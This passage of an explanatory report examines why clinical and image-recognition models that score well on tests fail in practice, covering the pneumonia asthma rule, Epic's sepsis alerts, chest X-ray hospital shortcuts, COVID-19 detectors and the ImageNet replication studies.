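Cooper and colleagues also explained that the ideal way to collect better data would be to send patients home or to hospital at random, but this would be unethical because some very sick people would end up at home. They planned to study records that included patients treated at home, and suggested a trial that would give the tool to only some doctors. The 46 findings had a smaller problem of the same kind. They were the most abnormal values from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor has to decide whether to admit a patient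 well before then.

People found the asthma rule by reading the rule sets, which took some patience because each final set contained between 90 and 427 rules. Nobody could read the neural network in the same way, but Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the network had certainly done so too.

The researchers could have repaired the network for asthma, for example by removing asthma from its inputs and retraining it. They decided not to use it on patients because they did not know what other errors it contained. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

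This caution reduced accuracy only slightly on the 14,199 patients. Caruana and colleagues put the neural network's AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from any of the other methods would require at least 27,000 test patients, and usually far more. The choice would have been harder on another of the project's data sets, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

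### A model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted to avoid having to choose between accuracy and readability. They used a generalised additive model, which calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a starting value that reflects the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of findings, such as age and cancer. This model fits the shape of each curve to the data, whereas in logistic regression every curve is a straight line. The average risk of about 10% is a log-odds of about −2.2. A finding that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the risk from 10% to about 23%.

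The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, few enough for a doctor to look at every graph. It also had the highest AUC of the models in the 2015 comparison:

| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (adds decision trees one after another) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single terms only | 0.854 |
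| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The most accurate model again gave asthma a negative score, meaning lower risk. A doctor who sees this in the model's graph can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If the doctor deletes it, an asthmatic patient gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still too low. Redrawing it requires an estimate of the true danger from outside the data. Either change would probably lower the AUC, because the asthmatic patients in the test set also benefited from intensive care.

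The graphs revealed other problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. If so, correcting the asthma weight in the 1990s had fixed only one of several similar errors. The heart rate graph showed no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the database recorded both normal and unmeasured heart rates as zero. Of all patients, 91% had a recorded heart rate of zero.

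Inspecting a model's graphs can expose an error when a graph looks wrong to somebody. The asthma graph contradicted what doctors knew, but an error in the expected direction would be much harder to notice. For example, cancer sharply raised the risk of death in the model, as doctors would expect. If cancer patients also received extra care, their risk at home would be even higher than the model showed, but the graph would still look reasonable. Caruana and colleagues stress that their models show correlations and that adding or removing other findings would change the curves. They could not tell whether a small jump in risk at age 67 reflected retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

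A model can also have too many terms for anyone to study them all. The same paper describes one that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, trained on nearly 200,000 patients with 3,956 findings each. The paper therefore examines only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. In conference slides, Caruana (2017) imagines a medical model with an AUC of 0.95 and argues that it is unsafe to use until an expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia work supports this as a minimum requirement, but does not show that it is enough to make a model safe.

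### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis plays a part in about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released a model to warn doctors of patients likely to develop sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model was a form of logistic regression based on data from three health care organisations. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it about every 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

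Michigan had supplied none of the training data, so a test there counted as external validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, which Wong, Otles and colleagues called "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

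At the alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of them and miss the other 47. It would also flag about 170 patients who did not have sepsis. Staff who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins.

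The choice of definition matters because a billing code covers a whole hospital stay and does not give the hour when sepsis started. A test based on billing codes can therefore count high scores as correct even if they came late in the stay, when treatment was already under way. It also leaves out any case that no doctor recognised. A 2023 evaluation by Cull and colleagues, which also used billing codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for the same version of the model. That study covered different patients, so the definition may not explain the whole gap between 0.83 and 0.63.

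### Predictions made after doctors had acted

The Michigan researchers had counted only scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis, but this still overstated the model's performance. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 a.m. and orders a blood test and antibiotics. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so at 10:20 the score jumps from 4 to 15. At 1:00 p.m. the patient's organs begin to fail, and the case meets the definition. A test that counts every score before 1:00 records a correct warning more than two hours ahead, although the doctor, who already suspected sepsis, learned nothing from it.

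Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. As a sign that doctors suspected sepsis, they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use in suspected sepsis). In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition. The researchers took each patient's highest score during three different periods:

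| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it is weak evidence that the system can predict sepsis. The 0.47 is no better than guessing, and it covers the only period in which an alert could have given doctors new information.

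The model's use of doctors' orders explains only part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Prediction also seems to be harder earlier in a stay, when any model has less information. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, personal details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

Using each patient's highest score may also have made Epic's model look less accurate. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within 5 hours of arrival, enough time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours and could receive more than 250 scores, so they had far more chances of a high score. But hospitals that use the alerts face the same problem, because longer stays create more chances of a false alarm.

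### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system trains or adjusts it on its own records. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions in one hospital's emergency department and found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old.

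*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also did well on the test that the original had failed. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

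False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, because Epic advises that the score is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

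Doctors' decisions still affect the label. The study counted a suspected infection only if the patient had both a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. The alerts were live at the time, so an alert could have prompted the orders that then confirmed it as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived.

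In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version without showing doctors its scores. Their study covered 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They tested the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that hospitals use for quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

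The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below seriously ill patients. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate test, but counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before treatment did not drop significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. However, another measure of accuracy rose at the same time, so the lactate comparison may have covered a sicker group of patients.

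Even a correct prediction may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the silent test, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before that point, at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms.

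There is little evidence that either version saves lives. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after one hospital introduced alerts based on the original model, but Dutta and colleagues consider that result highly prone to bias. Staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment is no better. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that sepsis patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with the original model.

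### Why readability would not have been enough

Treatment lowered the death rate in the pneumonia records but was missing from the models' inputs, so a dangerous condition looked safe. The Epic model did have treatment among its inputs, and these revealed what doctors already suspected. All of these models could score well on held-out patients because doctors had treated them the same way as the patients in the training data.

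The pneumonia researchers found their error before use because they read the rules and held back the model they could not read. But the original Epic model was a logistic regression, the same kind of model the pneumonia researchers had chosen for safety. An expert who inspected its weights would probably have seen nothing wrong with antibiotics raising the score, since patients on antibiotics really are more likely to have sepsis. The problem was the timing of the information, which the weights do not show. A stress test exposed it by counting only the scores from before the doctor's first order. The test needed only the times of orders, which hospitals already record.

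These evaluations do not establish whether Epic's developers overlooked the problem before release or knew of it and left it untested. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the repaired version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

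## Chest X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital

The pneumonia and sepsis models went wrong because hospital records reflect what doctors decided. An X-ray is a picture of the patient's chest, but it also carries traces of the machine, the staff and the hospital that produced it, and a neural network can pick these up. In 2018, researchers found that much of the high test score of a network trained to detect pneumonia probably came from recognising which hospital an image came from. Two years later, many developers of COVID-19 detectors assembled training data with a worse version of the same fault.

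### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for any decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. Recognising cows by the grass behind them is one example.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates the idea with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures indicated that the network's makers wanted it to use shape, and a held-out test with the same layout would not show which rule it had learned. The network had learned position, and its accuracy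 fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

Geirhos and colleagues warn that making a data set many times larger does not remove shortcuts. Animals take shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising given their poor colour vision.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

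For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources.

| Source | Images | Patients | Images labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

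Mount Sinai's rate was so high partly because most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its criteria for labelling an image as pneumonia were also looser. Software labelled the images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each network on held-out patients from those two sources and on all the Indiana images, which they had not used for training. The table gives the AUCs.

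| Trained on | NIH test patients | Mount Sinai test patients | Both groups pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test patients, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients. The last two scores were about the same as those of the networks trained on one source.

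A test on pooled patients can give a higher score than a test on either group because the AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and many of the pooled pairs come from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images, and the NIH about 80% of the images without pneumonia. So in about 73% of pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other patient is from the NIH. A network that rates every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right without looking at anyone's lungs. In another 18% of pairs both patients are from Mount Sinai, and in 7% both are from the NIH. The last 2% pair an NIH patient who has pneumonia with a Mount Sinai patient who doesn't, and the network gets all of those wrong. If it does as well within each hospital as the table shows, its pooled AUC should be

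0.73 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.93

which is almost exactly what the researchers measured. Zech and colleagues also tried a rule that ignored the image altogether and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the pooled patients was 0.861.

This is possible only if the network can detect where an image came from, so the researchers trained another network to identify the source. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the source without the token. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of the 49 were each enough on their own to identify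 the source with at least 95% certainty. The clues probably included small differences in how each hospital took, processed or compressed its images.

Even so, a network's ability to name the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia detector used this information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns against that inference. Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the detector did use it.

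### Changing the pneumonia rates

The researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two sources. They trained a network on each set. If the networks relied only on signs of disease in the lungs, the division of cases should have made little difference to their scores.

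| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on pooled test patients | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on equal rates did about equally well on both tests. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, and that this inflated the pooled score. The evidence that it also made them worse at a new hospital is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the lowest score there (0.55 to 0.73) overlaps the one for the network trained on equal rates (0.65 to 0.82).

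If data from several hospitals is pooled and split at random, the test won't reveal that a network relies on recognising the hospital, because doing so helps as much in the test as it did in training. Zech and colleagues took the usual precaution of keeping each patient in only one set, which stops a network from scoring well by recognising patients but not by recognising hospitals. Testing on a hospital left out of training, as they did with Indiana, removes that advantage.

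Using data from only one hospital may not avoid the problem either. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

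### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, research teams rushed to build networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and many reported very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of these teams had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. At Mount Sinai, by contrast, two-thirds of the images had no pneumonia, so a network that could identify only the hospital would still make many mistakes.

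To see what such detectors learned, the researchers trained networks in the same way. Their negative images were the NIH's 112,120 X-rays, which predate the pandemic. The positives came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers. The researchers also put together a data set that they expected to be safer, with all its images from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from several hospitals in the same regional system.

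Both groups of networks had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the data set they were trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each group on the other data set, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Both groups lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing, so training on the Spanish data had not prevented the problem.

The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not cause it. The gap might also have arisen because X-rays printed in scientific papers show unusually clear signs of disease, while many people who test positive have nothing visible on their X-ray. But the gap remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

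The researchers then used three methods to find out what the networks were relying on. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, sometimes picked out the lungs, but often also picked out the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm. Next, the researchers trained other networks to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the borders of the picture.

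Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. When they replaced the marker on one negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one, the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive image only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the diagnosis would not have changed. These single examples show that a marker can have a very large effect, but not how often it decides a diagnosis.

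DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of COVID-19 accounted for less than half of the networks' performance. About half of that performance disappeared when the networks were tested on outside images, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that worked in both data sets, such as the patient's position.

The developers of these detectors could have known about the problem, because the study by Zech and colleagues had appeared two years earlier. But images of the new disease were scarce, and developers used what they could get. In a systematic review of work from January to early October 2020, researchers found 2,212 studies of machine learning for COVID-19 imaging and examined in detail the 62 that passed their quality checks. They judged none of the models in those studies fit for clinical use. In 48 of the 62 studies, the developers had tested only on data from the same source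 as the training data. In 16, the comparison group came from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could have done well by telling adults from children. The reviewers also found faults unrelated to shortcuts, such as including very few COVID-19 patients.

The detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

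### The story of the tank detector

Many people first hear about shortcuts through a story about the US Army. In a common version, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It correctly classifies all 100 photographs they held back, but does no better than chance on new ones taken by the Pentagon. Somebody eventually notices that the original tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs all on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

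*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story published since 1992 and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on almost everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were and whether the tanks appeared in sunshine or under cloud. None leads to an original report. The likely source is a conference in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a network that detected tanks in photographs. Fredkin recalled suggesting from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that this was true. A team at Philco-Ford did work on detecting tanks in aerial photographs at the time, but its image processing removed overall brightness, and one member later recalled that the method worked well.

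The same essay argues that the story exaggerates the danger. If shortcuts often ruined systems in real use, people would presumably give real examples instead of repeating a fiction from the 1960s. The chest X-ray studies only partly answer this argument. They show that shortcuts can produce excellent test scores in medical imaging, but researchers trained these networks for experiments and did not use them to treat patients.

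### How well the remedies work

External validation exposed the fault in both studies, but it can't detect a shortcut that works in every hospital. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network may do well in hospitals everywhere but be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet. Like the sepsis alerts, it would mostly detect cases doctors had already found. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) still describes the chest drain as a typical shortcut for this condition.

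Balancing the sources removes one particular shortcut. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the gap between the pooled score and the Indiana score almost vanished, so the pooled score became a better guide to performance at Indiana. However, they balanced the rates by leaving out most of their images, and the resulting network scored 0.732 at Indiana, compared with 0.815 for the network trained on all the unbalanced data. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, but the comparison suggests that a network that relies on a shortcut can still be the better choice for a new hospital, because it has also learned more about the disease.

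Collecting balanced data from the start avoids throwing images away. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply images both with and without the disease. Janizek adds that better data made a large difference in their experiments, while network design made little. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this emphasis on data. Its researchers trained networks to check whether COVID-19 images differed from the others in sharpness or contrast. They found both differences in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The networks checked only for sharpness and contrast, so the three collections may contain other shortcuts.

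Removing known cues is hard. Covering the metal token would not have hidden the hospital in Zech's images, because most regions of the image were enough to identify it. Developers can also train a network to discard any information about the source. This fails for data like the COVID-19 collections, where source and disease match perfectly, because a network that cannot distinguish the sources also cannot distinguish patients with COVID-19 from those without it. Where the match is only partial, the method can remove useful information along with the shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that differences between hospitals may reflect real differences in disease severity.

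Developers can also edit the training images. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray while leaving the rest of the picture largely unchanged. Radiologists judged the results realistic 93% of the time. Tests with these images showed that several chest X-ray models were using signs of one disease as a shortcut for another. Adding edited images to the training data removed that shortcut. The method should work well for cues that developers think of varying, but it would not have revealed the reversed images at Mount Sinai.

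### Do current models still use shortcuts?

Newer network designs alone have not solved the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four large public X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of source. Its researchers, like Janizek, blamed the data more than the designs. The problem may be growing more serious, because hospitals in poorer regions increasingly screen for tuberculosis and pneumonia with networks trained elsewhere. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how a network could learn to read a code that a large teaching hospital's scanners stamp in the corner of every image, then be moved to a clinic whose scanner stamps a different code or none. Many developers now start from a large pretrained model and adapt it to several tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the original model can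 spread to all of them.

Large multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can take a different shortcut. Developers often test them with multiple-choice questions about medical images, and the wording can give away the answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026) examined six of these question sets for cues such as an unusually specific answer option.

Researchers can measure this effect by removing the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models this way on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Most of the models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it correctly refused to answer.

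*MIRAGE* (2026) found an even stronger effect in leading models of early 2026. For every model on every test, the score without any images was larger than the improvement from adding them. A model that scored 70% with images, for example, must have scored more than 35% without them. The researchers also trained a fairly small language model on questions and answers alone, without any X-rays. It beat all the leading multimodal models and human radiologists on held-out questions from a chest radiology test.

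These results show that high scores on such tests are poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray. They do not show that a model ignores the X-ray when it has one, since a good radiologist might also guess many answers from the wording. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, in which a model is asked whether an X-ray shows a particular condition, then asked the same question about another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer is the opposite. A model that gives the same answer both times must be wrong about one of the two patients, and its answers for that pair do not depend on whether the condition is present in the image.

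## Image classifiers tested on photographs like their training data

In 2019, classifiers of everyday photographs were found to lose accuracy even on new pictures taken from the same website and chosen by the same procedure as the original test pictures. A later study traced most of that loss to a flaw in the new test, but accuracy fell much more on photographs with unusual backgrounds and camera angles. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have since done far better on such photographs, which is the best evidence so far that broader training data helps.

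### How ImageNet was built

ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Its most widely used version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish", "throne" and "payphone". Its makers searched Flickr and other image sites for each class, then showed the results to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers picked out the photographs that showed the right object, and only those picked by a convincing majority entered the test set.

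This procedure favoured front views because, as *Objaverse* (2022) points out, people usually photograph objects from the front, and few would photograph a television from behind. The workers' votes then removed many photographs in which the object was hard to recognise. Because the training and test photographs shared these biases, a network could score well without being able to recognise a chair from behind. In 2015, researchers announced that a network had beaten human accuracy on the test.

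### The rebuilt test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure for building ImageNet as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions, and chose ten photographs per class, or 10,000 in all.

To make the new test as hard as the old one, the researchers matched the two on selection frequency, the share of workers who pick a photograph as an example of its class. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish photographs would come from that range.

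Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs:

| Network | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

With 10,000 photographs, chance could account for only about one point. A more worrying explanation was that researchers had spent nearly ten years tuning their networks against the same test photographs. In that case, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. But the networks kept almost the same ranking, and their scores followed a straight line:

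new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the progress on ImageNet was real, and that the new photographs must be slightly harder despite the effort to match them to the old ones.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of photographs. It compares three test sets of correctly labelled photographs drawn from the same pool of Flickr candidates. On the photographs that workers most often picked as matching their label (average selection frequency 0.93), accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on a set with an average of 0.85, and 11.8 points lower on a set with an average of 0.73, chosen to match the selection frequencies of the original test. This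 14-point range was about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks developed after AlexNet.

### Why the new photographs were harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching itself had let in harder photographs. Recht and colleagues had only about ten workers vote on each photograph, so each selection frequency was a rough estimate.

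Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads, and another contains 10,240 fair coins. Someone who wants fair coins that "match" the first pile flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About ten will pass. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but if flipped again they will land heads only about half the time.

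The Flickr candidates were like the fair coins. Nobody had filtered them yet, so many were poor examples of their class, and some of these got high scores by luck. An original ImageNet photograph with the same score was more likely to deserve it. In a simplified model, the photographs in the rebuilt set have selection frequencies that follow a mixture:

n/(n + k) × ImageNet's distribution + k/(n + k) × the unfiltered Flickr distribution

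Here n is the number of workers who judge each photograph, and k depends on the shape of the two distributions. If k is 4, as in the paper's illustration, 29% of the test set mixture comes from the unfiltered pool when ten workers judge each photograph, and 9% when forty do.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed the photographs to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had found 71% for the originals and 73% for the new ones. After correcting for the difference between the two sets, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The correction also lowered the slope of the line in their data from 1.13 to 1.01, which removed the evidence that better networks lose less accuracy.

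The team checking ImageNet had made a hidden assumption that photographs with equal votes were equally clear. The mistake was hard to see because the team had used the same votes to choose the photographs and to check the match. Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five of the original votes per photograph and checked the result against the remaining votes. The average selection frequency was 2 to 3 points lower in the remaining votes than in the five used for matching.

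After the correction, there is little evidence that the networks fail on new photographs as clear as the old ones. But they still lost about eight points because the new photographs were slightly less clear, even though about four in five workers recognised the objects in them. An ImageNet score therefore applies to photographs about as clear as those the makers' voting rule selected, and the pictures people take themselves haven't been filtered that way.

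### ObjectNet: unusual backgrounds and angles

ObjectNet, a stress test that Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, departed from the conventions of ImageNet's photographs, which the rebuilt test set had deliberately kept. Its images, taken by contributors recruited online, show objects such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Leading networks did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

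*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that this comparison was partly unfair. ObjectNet's pictures often show several objects in a cluttered scene, and Barbu and colleagues gave the networks the whole scene instead of the part that contained the labelled object. If the labelled object is a teapot next to a chair, a network that correctly recognises the chair gets no credit.

Clutter is probably not the whole explanation, because unusual angles cause errors even without it. *Objaverse* rendered three-dimensional models of single objects on a plain background, each from 12 random directions. Image-recognition models scored much lower on a random view than when recognising the object in any of the 12 views counted as a success. This comparison overstates the effect of the angle, since 12 attempts will succeed more often than one in any case, but the pictures contained no other objects to confuse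 the models.

The general hazard was known by 2011, when researchers published work on the biases of image collections, including tests of how well a classifier trained on one collection did on another. ImageNet's standard test did not check for this hazard.

### Networks that tie on the test

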